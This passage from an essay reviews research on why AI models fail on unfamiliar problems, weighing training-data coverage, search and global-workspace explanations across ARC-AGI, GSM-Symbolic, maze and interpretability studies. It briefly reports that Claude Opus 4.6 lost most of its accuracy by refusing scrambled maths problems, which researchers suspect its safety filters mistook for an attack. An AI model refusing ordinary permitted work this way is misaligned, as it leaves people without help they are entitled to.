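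Base 9 has no digit for nine, so a column carries as soon as it reaches nine. To add 27 and 15, you add 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three left over. You write 3 and carry 1, and the answer is 43. GPT-4, the strongest of the four models, got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. It had understood the instruction to use base 9 reasonably well, since it was right 90% of the time when Wu and colleagues asked it for the next whole number in that base.

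| Number base | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, 16 worked examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 88.7% |

The column without examples fits the first prediction. Bases 9 and 11 are the closest to base 10, but GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are more common. On guitar chords, it likewise did best with the altered tuning that guitarists use most. In chess, its accuracy fell from 87.8% to 53.6% when the starting squares of some pieces were swapped, close to the 50% expected from guessing, although it correctly named those pieces' new squares.

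The last column is harder to interpret. GPT-4's weights were the same in both columns, so the improvement came entirely from the examples in the prompt. Like the driver abroad, GPT-4 already had the separate skills, since it could carry digits and mostly count in base 9, but it needed a few demonstrations to combine them. A workspace theorist could say that it failed to combine them unaided because it lacked a broadcast. But if sixteen worked examples can largely make up for that lack, the architecture needs little change. Wu and colleagues stress the gap that remained and doubt that more examples would close it.

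The best-known study of this kind came a year later. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 school-level word problems from GSM8K, a public collection, and wrote 50 variants of each with new names and numbers, which they called GSM-Symbolic. All 25 models they tested tended to do worse on the variants, and adding a single clause to a problem cut accuracy by up to 65%. They concluded that language models have limited ability to reason logically.

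The first part of this finding has not held up well. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-tested 20 of the models with a statistical method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. Only eight showed a significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the original problems, which explained four of these eight cases. For five of the eight models, the effect disappeared when they changed the prompt format. They did not re-test the variants with an added clause.

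Models may do worse with larger numbers because of gaps in their training data. Długosz and colleagues point out that large numbers probably appear less often in that data, though models also split them into more tokens, which could itself make the arithmetic harder. The re-test therefore undermines the claim that models cannot reason, but it is consistent with the claim that they do better on what they have seen more often.

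Newer models still lose some accuracy on such tests, but the strongest lose much less. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) found that all the recent models it tested did worse on GSM-Symbolic than on the original problems, though Długosz and colleagues found small drops of this kind unreliable. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 problems in seven ways, each at several strengths. The stronger models largely coped with changes of format and wording, but they did badly when they should have declined to answer, especially when the question assumed something impossible. This looks more like the failure of self-monitoring that Chandaria and colleagues described than a gap in mathematical knowledge.

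In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) used harder problems, from a mathematics competition for strong American school students. They scrambled the text in 13 ways, for example by reversing words or weaving two problems together. In most cases they also told the model how to undo the change. On average, accuracy fell by 3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two models with published weights, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, lost 53% and 47%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. The researchers suspect that its safety filters mistook scrambled text for an attack.

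Gemini again did better with the more common format. It solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along rows, but 65% when it ran up and down columns. The two strongest models still coped well with most of the changes. The competition problems were already public, so a model that could unscramble one might have remembered its solution. The small drops in accuracy therefore show that these models can follow an unusual decoding rule, but not that they can solve a new problem.

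One result doesn't fit the coverage explanation. Golikov and colleagues gave models several unrelated problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the models with published weights did worse on that problem than when they saw it alone, although it was unchanged and so just as familiar. The researchers attribute the drop to earlier working that kept drawing the models' attention.

In March 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% on version 3 of ARC-AGI. By then the best models could handle altered versions of familiar tasks, but they still failed almost completely in unfamiliar games.

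### Knowledge coverage in the ARC puzzles

ARC Prize had already proposed the coverage explanation for its own tests. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet and his colleagues argue that reasoning models can reliably automate a type of task if the training data covers the relevant knowledge well enough and answers can be checked automatically. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions, and in 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect score in a leading programming contest. Chollet and his colleagues conclude that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, is "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage".

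They also found signs that ARC puzzles had entered the training data. ARC's files store each colour as a number, and the test prompt contained only grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours. Yet the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think included the correct ARC colours for two of the numbers, green for 3 and magenta for 6.

This does not show that it had seen the private puzzles. It could have learned the colour code from the hundreds of version 1 puzzles that have been public since 2019. A developer can also prepare a model much more thoroughly without any leak. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a model could write new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions automatically and then train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, so that almost any private puzzle would closely resemble one in the training data. ARC Prize believes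 that something like this happened with versions 1 and 2, but it can't say whether the developers intended it or how much it raised the scores.

ARC Prize's 2025 competition gives the second prediction some direct support. The winning team, from Nvidia, reached 24% on the private version 2 puzzles with a small model. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to reach that score. However, the team also let its model adjust its weights while working on each puzzle, so we can't credit the data alone.

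The fall in scores from version 1 to version 2 may also reflect training data coverage. The public had been studying version 1 for more than five years when version 2 came out. The table uses figures that Vahdati and colleagues collected up to February 2026, and the last column gives the drop as a share of the version 1 score.

| Solver | Version 1 | Version 2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindsAI (competition team, 2024 and 2025 entries) | 55.5% | 12.6% | 77% |
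| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | 54.2% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | 68.8% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96.0% | 84.6% | 12% |
| Average person | 76% | 60% | 21% |

Vahdati and colleagues instead conclude that the drop occurs because AI systems of every design are poor at combining steps. They calculate that a version 1 puzzle takes 1.3 steps on average and a version 2 puzzle 2.7, while the format and basic ideas stay the same. A workspace theorist would predict something similar, since people could not chain two operations on a digit they never consciously saw.

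But the average person's score also dropped by about a fifth, so some of the fall must be due to harder puzzles. Opus 4.6's score dropped only slightly more, and Gemini 3 Deep Think's dropped less. By September 2026 the best version 2 score had reached 95.0%. If the coverage explanation is right, the gap should close as puzzles of the new kind accumulate, but longer search or better training methods could also have closed it.

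Training data coverage probably doesn't fully explain the results even on these puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, language models that answer without first reasoning in writing still did poorly on version 1 in March 2026, more than six years after its puzzles became public.

### Keys, doors and an unexplained switch

Mazes allow a more direct comparison of a familiar rule with an unfamiliar one. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (Guruprasad, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses mazes on small grids, in which a model has to guide an agent to a goal. The agent can turn left or right, move forward, pick something up, toggle something or declare that it has finished. In some mazes a locked door blocks the way. To open it, the agent picks up a key by standing on it, then toggles the door from the next cell. In others a gate blocks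 the way, and the agent opens it by standing on a switch and toggling it. The model is not told what any of these objects does.

The two mechanisms take about the same effort to operate. But a key has the same colour as its door, and the idea that keys open doors appears very often in the models' training data. The switch is a circle on a tile, and nothing in the picture connects it to a gate elsewhere in the maze.

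The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6-27B, on the same 50 mazes. Claude solved four and the others solved one each, for a total of 6 out of 150 episodes. Forty-five of the mazes were not solved by any model.

The models had partial success with keys and doors. They opened 15 doors, and four of their six solutions came in mazes with keys and doors. In one of these, Kimi used two keys on two doors in the right order. The models solved none of the 105 episodes that contained a switch and gate. In 38 of these episodes, the agent stood on a working switch, where a single toggle would have opened the gate. Only two of the 132 toggles the models issued in the whole study flipped a switch.

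Length also mattered, since no model solved a maze that needed more than 45 actions. But among the 69 episodes below that limit, the number of gates explained about a quarter of the variation in the agents' progress, while the length of the shortest solution explained about 1%. The unfamiliar mechanism was therefore an obstacle apart from the length of the maze.

This fits the first prediction, but the test conditions complicate it. Before the main evaluation, Guruprasad and colleagues compared 12 set-ups on 15 other mazes, with 45 episodes per set-up. The model solved 27 of 45 episodes when it received both an image and a text description of the current state, but only 5 when it received the image alone. The researchers then gave the models only images in the main evaluation, because they wanted them to work out the effect of each action by comparing pictures. They warn that the low scores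 reflect performance under that condition, not the models' general ability. Some of the failures may have been due to poor vision. The models also had no running record of their own reasoning, only a summary of events and pictures of the last few steps.

The same comparison included a prompt that explained how each mechanism worked. If the models failed only because they didn't know what a switch does, the explanation should have helped, but they solved 25 episodes with it and 27 without it. This counts against the coverage explanation, though not decisively, because the figures combine all 15 mazes and other changes could hide an improvement on switches.

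The training data probably covered switches too. Switches that open gates are common in video games, and data drawn from a large part of the internet must include many descriptions of them. The model lacked the information that this particular circle was a switch, but it could have found out by toggling it once. If there was a gap in the training, it was probably a lack of practice at experimenting.

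The models' behaviour supports this reading. Claude's reasoning had a median length of 234 tokens after a move that achieved nothing, compared with 579 after a move that made progress, so it reasoned least when its picture of the maze had just turned out to be wrong. It often ended an episode by driving repeatedly into a wall. Kimi revisited areas it had already covered, and Qwen mostly turned on the spot. More reasoning did not solve the problem. Kimi and Qwen produced over 20 times as much text as Claude for each new cell they reached, but they solved fewer mazes.

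Guruprasad and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion rests on one unfamiliar mechanism and that they did not test people. They also did not train a model on switch mazes, and such training would test the second prediction. If it helped with switches but not with another unfamiliar device, that would suggest a gap that developers have to fill one mechanism at a time.

### High scores on unpublished games

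The coverage explanation has the most trouble accounting for the success of recent models on version 3 of ARC-AGI, whose scored games are private. These games work differently from the public ones and contain no recognisable objects such as keys, so every mechanism is as unfamiliar to a player as the switch was to the maze agents. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% on these games, consistent with its poor performance in the mazes. A few months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features, which is hard to explain if success requires training on the same type of task.

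The games might have leaked, but more plausibly developers trained on large numbers of similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* anticipates this and treats it as a form of overfitting that the official scores should discount as far as possible. Games suit such training because the program can check automatically whether the player has won. Outsiders do not know whether OpenAI trained its models this way.

The scores of smaller models are consistent with this answer. Inkling 2 Small, for example, does far better on version 2 than on version 3, as we would expect if there were now plenty of training material for the older puzzles but not for the games. But smaller models may also be worse at exploring, whatever their training. Gaps in training data also can't explain why Astra scored so differently on the two harnesses, since its training was the same on both.

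Even if OpenAI trained Astra on similar games, we would still need to know what Astra learned from them. ARC Prize tried to make its games differ from one another, so the solution to one should be of little use in the next. But a way of playing could carry over, such as trying each key, comparing the screen before and after, and dropping a theory when it stops working. If Astra learned this from thousands of other games, then training data repaired the failure, as the coverage explanation predicts. But it did so by giving Astra practice at handling new games, and the ability to handle new problems is much of what conscious processing is supposed to provide in people.

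This weakens the argument that machines need a special mechanism to handle novelty, because a network could acquire the ability through ordinary training. The ability might still be narrow. A model that experiments well on ARC's coloured grids may not do so elsewhere, and Guruprasad and colleagues did not test Astra in their mazes.

### How new a new problem is to a person

Chollet and his colleagues think human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in the way machine reasoning is. This is probably too strong. By their own account, ARC tasks rely on ideas that children typically acquire before the age of four, such as the idea that an object continues to exist when it moves. An adult playing an ARC game also has decades of experience with buttons, screens and puzzles, so very little besides the rule is new to them.

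Wu and colleagues suggest that people might also do worse on the altered tasks under time pressure, but not necessarily if they had plenty of time. They did not test any people, but the suggestion is plausible. Most adults have never added in base 9, but they know how to carry, and after an explanation they could work through a sum slowly and check it. Their experience covers the parts of the task, and the extra time lets them combine them.

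Global workspace theory also assumes that the parts of a solution are already there. Baars says consciousness reorganises knowledge that a person already has, and Dehaene and Naccache's account requires a specialised process for each step. A person needs both the parts and a way to connect them, so coverage and broadcast are not rival explanations in people. To show that a machine lacks the connection, we would first have to show that it has the parts. GPT-4's base 9 sums come closest to meeting this condition, and a few examples removed most of that failure.

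People may still need much less experience of a new kind of task than machines do. A person can start solving ARC puzzles after seeing a handful, while the winners of the 2025 competition needed hundreds of thousands of artificial ones to reach 24%. This fits Goyal and Bengio's claim that machines need more examples because they lack the right built-in assumptions. But the comparison leaves out earlier learning. The person has spent a lifetime seeing and handling objects, and the competition models started with far less of that experience. Chollet's formula would count this learning as part of what the solver started with, but nobody knows how to measure it for a person.

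## Search and adaptation as the explanation

A solver can know every part of a solution and still never combine the right ones. According to the search explanation, solving a new problem requires trying many candidate solutions and checking them, and AI models failed because they tried too few or could not tell which were right. Some solvers also adapt by changing their own weights while they work on a problem.

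### The arithmetic of trying

Suppose a solver for grid puzzles has 50 basic operations, such as mirroring the grid or recolouring the largest object. These make 50 × 50 = 2,500 two-step programs, which a computer can test in moments, but 50⁵ = 312.5 million five-step programs. In general, n operations make n^d programs of d steps. Vahdati and colleagues blame this growth for the fall in scores from version 1 of ARC-AGI to version 2. Guidance reduces the number of programs to test. If the solver has learned to consider only five plausible operations at each step, it has 3,125 five-step programs to test.

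A language model does not work through a list of programs. It produces a whole solution, and a second request may produce a different one. If each try is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of k tries is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent try has about a 98% chance of solving it when given 200 tries, provided that something reliably picks out the right answer.

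The formula also assumes that the tries are independent. A model that averages 2% may always solve two puzzles in every hundred and have no chance at the other 98. In that case, 200 tries per puzzle leave it at 2%. A weak check also reduces the gain from repeated tries. If the check accepts one wrong answer in a hundred, 200 independent tries with a 2% chance of success yield about four right answers and two wrong ones that pass. A solver that picks one of these six at random is wrong a third of the time.

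### Searching among programs

In program synthesis, the solver looks for a program that turns every example input into its output. In the earlier puzzle with the sliding red cell, each guess at the rule is a candidate program. Only "slide red until it touches grey" passes all three examples, so the solver runs that one on the test grid. The solver can check its guesses against the examples without being told the answer.

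Until 2023, according to Vahdati and colleagues, no method scored above 20% on version 1, and the best ones searched through programs by brute force. They find that unguided search still rarely exceeds 30%, while guided systems reach 72% to 80%. In 2025 the guide was usually a language model. *ARC Prize 2025* describes two such systems, one by Jeremy Berman and one by E. Pang. The model proposes many programs, the software analyses their results on the examples, and the model uses this feedback to improve them, until a program gets every example right. Berman's programs are instructions in plain English, and his system solved 79.6% of the public version 1 puzzles. Pang's programs are in Python and draw on a growing library of reusable pieces. They solved 77.1%, at $3.97 a puzzle.

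ARC Prize calls this kind of cycle a refinement loop, a process that repeatedly uses feedback to make a program slightly better. The clearest test of the search explanation is a loop that Poetiq published for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. On version 2, the model scored 31% alone at $0.81 a puzzle and 54% inside the loop at $31 a puzzle. Its weights were the same in both cases, so search or checking was part of what it had lacked. But the loop cost 38 times as much and left 46% of the puzzles unsolved, and Poetiq had designed it for this kind of task.

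A reasoning model can run a similar loop in its chain of thought, proposing a rule, noticing a mismatch and starting again. Gemini 3 Pro solved one version 1 puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons for longer, used 138,000 on it. A long search therefore doesn't prove that a problem needed one. ARC Prize (2025) nevertheless drew the sweeping conclusion that "refinement is intelligence".

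Better training can replace some of this search. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on version 1 at about $4,500 a puzzle. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64, and Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of the saving to fewer attempts per puzzle. The newer model presumably had a higher chance of success on each attempt (p) and so needed fewer attempts (k). If we had tested both models with one attempt each, we might have blamed o3's failures on too little search or on gaps in its training, and both explanations would have been partly right.

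### Training on the puzzle itself

Test-time training changes the network while it works on a puzzle. The solver takes the few example pairs, usually makes altered copies of them by rotating the grids or swapping colours, and adjusts the weights until the network does well on the examples. It then fills in the test grid. This is a search over settings of the weights, guided by the error on the examples.

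The winning Nvidia team from the previous section combined this method with its artificial training puzzles, at a cost of $0.20 a puzzle. Vahdati and colleagues report that every system above 70% on version 1 adapted to each task in some way, and that adaptation added 20 to 30 points. They count adjusted prompts and adaptive search as adaptation, along with weight changes, so the figure does not measure the effect of test-time training alone.

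CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Andrew Gu, has no earlier training. For each puzzle, it starts with a new network of 76,000 random weights and adjusts them to find the shortest description of that puzzle. This takes about 20 minutes on one ordinary graphics card. *ARC Prize 2025* reports scores of 20% to 34% on version 1 and 4% on version 2.

This result is hard to reconcile with the view that failures come only from gaps in training data, because CompressARC trains only on the puzzle it is solving. But its designers built certain symmetries of grids into the network, and Goyal and Bengio would count such assumptions as training data in another form. CompressARC also solves far fewer puzzles than the leading models.

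### Tiny networks that revise their answers

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, a two-layer network with 7 million weights. Training it took about three days on four high-end graphics processors. It scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, while DeepSeek's language model R1, which has 671 billion weights, scored 15.8% and 1.3%.

The network works with the puzzle, a draft answer and a scratch state, which is a set of numbers that serves roughly as a chain of thought. In the standard settings, it updates the scratch state six times and then uses it to revise the draft, which makes seven passes through the same two layers. Three of these rounds make one improvement step, and the network takes up to 16 steps, or 3 × 7 × 16 = 336 passes. During training it receives a correction after every step, so it learns to improve whatever draft it has.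 To answer an ARC puzzle, it solves 1,000 altered copies and submits the most common answers.

Researchers say this network has no pretraining, meaning it has never seen text or anything else besides puzzles. It does train on the examples from the puzzles on which it is later scored, though not on their answers. Each puzzle also has its own learned label. When Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) replaced the labels with blank or random ones in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, the score on 400 puzzles dropped from 40% to zero. The network therefore cannot solve a new puzzle without first training on it.

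Roye-Azar and colleagues also found that repeated revision at test time added little, raising accuracy from 38.25% after one cycle to 40.5% after four. Voting over the altered copies mattered more, since accuracy was 29.25% with a single try on the original puzzle.

Repetition helped more in other tests. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, gave networks arithmetic expressions with their results and asked for the missing operators. The expressions had up to eight numbers, which allows up to 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations of operators. In training, the results lay between 0 and 101. A single-pass network solved 78.5% of new expressions with results in that range, but only 7.5% of those with results between 102 and 201. Their recursive network of 13.6 million weights solved 96.3% and 71.2%. This large gain on out-of-distribution problems also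 depended on training, because the same network with a different training setting solved 99.6% and 17.9%.

In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) varied the amount of processing without changing the weights. They had trained a network on very hard Sudoku puzzles, using 16 processing steps per puzzle. It solved 85.1% of puzzles with 8 steps, 91.2% with 16, 94.8% with 32 and 96.7% with 64. The search explanation predicts this steady gain, at least for a kind of puzzle the network was trained on.

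On ARC these networks seem to lack a good way to check their answers. Ronan McGovern's *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that the correct answer was often among 1,000 candidates for more than 20% of puzzles at version 2 difficulty, but scores based on two submitted answers were well below that. The network outputs a finished grid, which can't be tested on the examples as a program can, so the answer has to be chosen by voting. The network also produces a signal that should indicate when its answer is right, but McGovern found it ineffective at test time.

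| Solver | Version 1 | Version 2 | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang's evolving Python programs | 77.1% | – | $3.97 a puzzle |
| Poetiq's loop around Gemini 3 Pro | – | 54% | $31 a puzzle |
| Nvidia team, test-time training | – | 24% | $0.20 a puzzle |
| CompressARC, no earlier training | 20–34% | 4% | about 20 minutes a puzzle on one graphics card |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 44.6% | 7.8% | about three days of training on four processors |
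| Glass and colleagues' network | 50.0% | 8.3% | – |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues' network | 59.5% | 11.7% | – |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, some public and some private, so small differences between rows mean little.

Glass and colleagues describe the draft answer in the original network as an information bottleneck, because nothing reaches the output except through it. In this respect it resembles a workspace. In their own network, the output depends only on the half of the internal state that changes slowly. This restriction raised Sudoku accuracy from 86.9% to 91.2%, mainly by discouraging memorisation, which fits the prediction from Bengio's prior that a bottleneck can help a learner generalise. But the bottleneck in these networks has hundreds of values for every cell of the puzzle, so its capacity is not small. There is also one network rather than many specialised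 processes, so there are no separate processes to receive a broadcast.

### Playing by making a map

*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that plays the ARC-AGI-3 games by search, without a language model or any learning. The program divides each screen into patches of a single colour, hides what looks like a status bar, and gives every distinct screen a code. It then builds a map in which the points are screens and the arrows are moves.

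The program tries a move it has not yet tested from the current screen, starting with clicks on patches that look like buttons. When it has tested all the promising moves there, it takes the shortest known route to a screen where some remain untested. When none remain on any known screen, it tries less promising moves.

They tested it on the six games of the 2025 preview, which have 52 levels. With up to 96,000 moves a game, it solved a median of 30 levels. Limited to 4,000 moves a game, it solved 10 levels in the three private games, while random play solved 6 and an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write code solved 5. In the official contest, a programming error limited it to 12 private levels, but it still placed third. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*, the winner solved 18.

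The program has nothing like a broadcast. Its map keeps every screen it has seen, so the map's capacity is not limited, and a single routine uses the map to pick the next move. But it solved levels whose solutions it could not have retrieved or practised, so they count as novel problems in the sense used here. If the claim is that no system of any kind can solve a novel problem without a broadcast, this program is a counterexample.

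The success is narrow, however. Rudakov and colleagues say that the method would fail in games where the same move can have different effects or the screen doesn't show everything that matters. It also failed on levels with too many possible screens. Random play solved six private levels only because the preview games were open to brute force. The final version 3 scoring limits the number of moves, which penalizes this style of play. A defender of the workspace theory can therefore fall back on the narrower claim that broadcast is necessary for solving new problems in few attempts.

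### Playing by writing Python

The Duck, from Tufa Labs, won ARC Prize's first milestone prize for version 3 in the summer of 2026. It uses a small open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and treats a game as an interactive programming exercise in which the game state appears as Python variables. The model reasons, writes and runs code, makes a move, looks at the result and repeats the cycle. It can look at the board as an image, as a grid of characters or through a tool that picks out regions. When the record gets long, the software discards the oldest messages.

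Tufa Labs found that handmade tools hurt the model's performance and that it did better when it improvised its own. ARC Prize's announcement includes no scores, so we can't say how many games The Duck solved. ARC Prize has scheduled the final results for 4 December 2026. The third-placed entry, forge, could search in the plainest sense, by generating several candidate moves and having an arbiter choose among them, but its best run had this feature switched off. This is weak evidence because it comes from one entry, but it suggests that generating more candidates doesn't help when the arbiter can't judge them.

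The Duck comes closer to a workspace than the mapping program does. Any code the model writes can use the Python variables, so a fact found by one piece of code is available to the next. But the variables are more like a shared notebook, because their contents don't compete for limited capacity and each piece of code gets only the values it reads, whereas a broadcast reaches every process. The Duck's success also cannot show that broadcast is unnecessary, because its language model may contain a broadcast mechanism.

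### Astra's compact models of the games

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, when playing version 3, turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models. Astra's notes recorded where objects were, what the rules seemed to be and which plans were unfinished, in a shorthand it invented as it played. In one game it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to mechanisms in colours 8 and 10. Another note combined a turn number with the player's position, what it was carrying and which way it was facing.

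ARC Prize also ran Astra in a set-up that let it execute code. In a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat, predict the patrols' movements, and check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

With OpenAI's memory features, Astra at its highest effort used 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline on average. It may still have searched as much as people do, because a player with a good model of a game can test plans in that model without making moves, and the score doesn't count this thinking. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $342 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted.

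Astra's notes also look like what Bengio had in mind, since each one relates a few concepts, such as a colour, a length and a direction. But the notes can't show whether a broadcast inside Astra produced them.

### Deliberate search as conscious thought

A workspace theorist may object that search and conscious processing are not rival explanations, because people search deliberately through conscious thought. Someone stuck on a puzzle holds one idea in mind, sees what is wrong with it and thinks of another. Dehaene and Naccache's account of the workspace already includes this kind of search. If they are right, a refinement loop in a machine does part of what conscious thought does in a person.

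The objection is plausible for people, but applying it to machines could make the workspace claim untestable, because any solver that succeeds by search would count as having a workspace. The mapping program shows why search and broadcast need to be kept separate. Search is a procedure, while broadcast is a way of connecting a system's parts. A system can search with a single routine, and a person can become conscious of an oncoming lorry without considering any alternatives.

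Extra attempts in a search raise k. A broadcast should raise p, the chance that each attempt succeeds, because knowledge from any part of the system can then be used to generate a candidate. It should also improve the check, because any part can supply a reason to reject a candidate. If a solution needs two pieces of knowledge that the system cannot bring together, p is zero and no number of attempts will help.

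This suggests that the explanations can be told apart by giving a model its full record, so that the harness losses described earlier play no part, and increasing the number of attempts. If its score keeps rising roughly as the formula predicts, it had not searched enough. If the score levels off and the failed candidates include the right answer, as in McGovern's results, the model lacks a way to check its answers. If the right answer never appears among them, the model lacks either some of the knowledge or a way to combine it, and testing each piece of knowledge separately can show which.

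The choice of problem also affects how to interpret a failure. The game cd82 has only two kinds of move, so there is little to search. If a model demonstrably knows both moves, remembers them and still fails after many attempts, that would be good evidence for a missing connection. The arithmetic expressions with missing operators require only one skill but have thousands of possible combinations, so even a system with a perfect broadcast should fail on them if it has little time.

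The most direct experiment would hold the number of attempts fixed and change only how freely the parts of the system share information. If the broadcast explanation is right, blocking this sharing should lower scores most on problems that combine knowledge from different fields. Adding a broadcast to a network usually adds computation too, and the results with Sudoku show that extra computation alone can raise scores, so the version without a broadcast should get the same amount of extra computation.

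## Whether language models already have a broadcast

Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked inside Claude models for activity that works like a global workspace, then removed it to see which abilities suffered. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they report that such activity exists and that flexible tasks depend on it. Their study comes close to the experiment in which the parts of a system share information less freely while everything else stays fixed, though it used language tasks instead of unfamiliar puzzles. One of the models they studied, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on version 3 of ARC-AGI.

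Transformers, the usual design for language models, have a broadcast in a weak sense. A transformer processes text in a fixed series of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to, so whatever one layer writes is available to all later layers. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The argument for a workspace in the brain starts from the premise that the brain's modules do not share information freely, so it seems not to apply to transformers.

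But a shared channel is not enough if the parts use different codes, because each part can then make little use of what the others write. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a common format would be useful to a language model because the network could write an intermediate result once and many later processes could read it. They investigated whether a small part of the residual stream has this role.

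### Reading off what a model could say

Experimenters usually identify conscious contents in people by what they can report, and Gurnee and colleagues started from the same criterion. Their instrument, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an internal state disposes the model to say, either immediately or later. It measures how much the model's final layer would change if someone slightly changed the numbers at an earlier layer ℓ:

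J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ for the token at position t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream at the final layer for the same token or a later one. The fraction stands for a table of numbers, the Jacobian matrix, which records how far each final number moves for a small change in each earlier one. The average runs over token positions and 1,000 sample texts. To read a state, the lens replaces all the remaining layers with this averaged table:

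lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U × norm(J_ℓ × h_ℓ))

The norm step rescales the numbers, W_U is the model's table for turning the final layer's output into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which gives a ranked list of words.

The method averages over many unrelated texts because a state can push the model towards a word for reasons specific to one text. Averaging largely cancels out these local effects, leaving the words that the state makes available if there is an occasion to say them.

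Suppose a state consisted of only two numbers, (3, 1), and that the lens's vector for "spider" picked out the first number and its vector for "ant" the second. The lens would rank "spider" above "ant". Swapping the numbers to give (1, 3) would replace "spider" with "ant". Gurnee and colleagues make similar swaps in real models. Because real states contain far more numbers and the vectors overlap, the researchers first calculate how much of each vector a state contains, then swap those amounts and leave the rest of the state unchanged.

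The J-space consists of the states that can be made by adding up a small number of these word vectors, typically no more than 25. At any one layer it accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. It can hold things that never appear in the text. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, the model wrote only the sentence, but the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven".

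Dehaene and Naccache point out in their commentary on the study that the lens was built to capture reportability. It is therefore almost true by construction that the model can report the contents of its J-space. The more interesting result is that the model also uses those contents in tasks where it doesn't report them.

### One content, many uses

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to get from webs to spiders and from spiders to eight. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with one hidden step like this, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

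To test whether any representation of the spider would have worked as well, the researchers derived each hidden concept in another way, from the model's average activity on texts that implied it. They then split the result into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part carried only 10–15% of the variation, yet swapping it alone redirected the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder redirected it in 28%, and in only 6% after the researchers stopped the change from leaking into the J-space. Most of what the model represents about the spider is therefore of little use for the next step, even though later layers have access to all of it. This is good evidence that a common format matters as well as a common channel.

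These questions chain two operations. A broadcast should also make the same content available to many different operations, so Gurnee and colleagues varied what the model had to do with one piece of content. They asked for the capital of France, the language most people speak there and the continent it is on, and swapped "France" for "China" in the same way each time. The model gave China's capital, language and continent.

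The full experiment had 16 such functions, four each for countries, months, animals and number words, and 12 possible swaps per function, for a total of 192 trials. The new answer ranked first in 76 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Countries did best, with 42 successes out of 48 at normal strength, and number words had none.

The swaps tended to fail where the original concept was only faintly present in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the results with number words. The model may calculate with small numbers outside its workspace, or it may hold them there in a form that the lens's vectors miss. The second explanation is plausible, because each vector stands for a single token and many ideas have no single-token name. But it makes the broadcast claim hard to test, since any failed swap can be blamed on the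 lens. The result for countries is strong evidence of broadcast for one kind of content, but the overall success rate is far from showing that all of the model's thinking works this way.

### Tasks that bypass the J-space

Workspace theory also predicts that practised processing does not need the broadcast. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on short passages whose language was obvious but never named. They swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while the model read the accompanying question. In a companion experiment, they used a passage broken into lines of similar length and changed every line count in the forties to the matching one in the sixties. The table gives one example of each.

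| What the model had to do | Normal result | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
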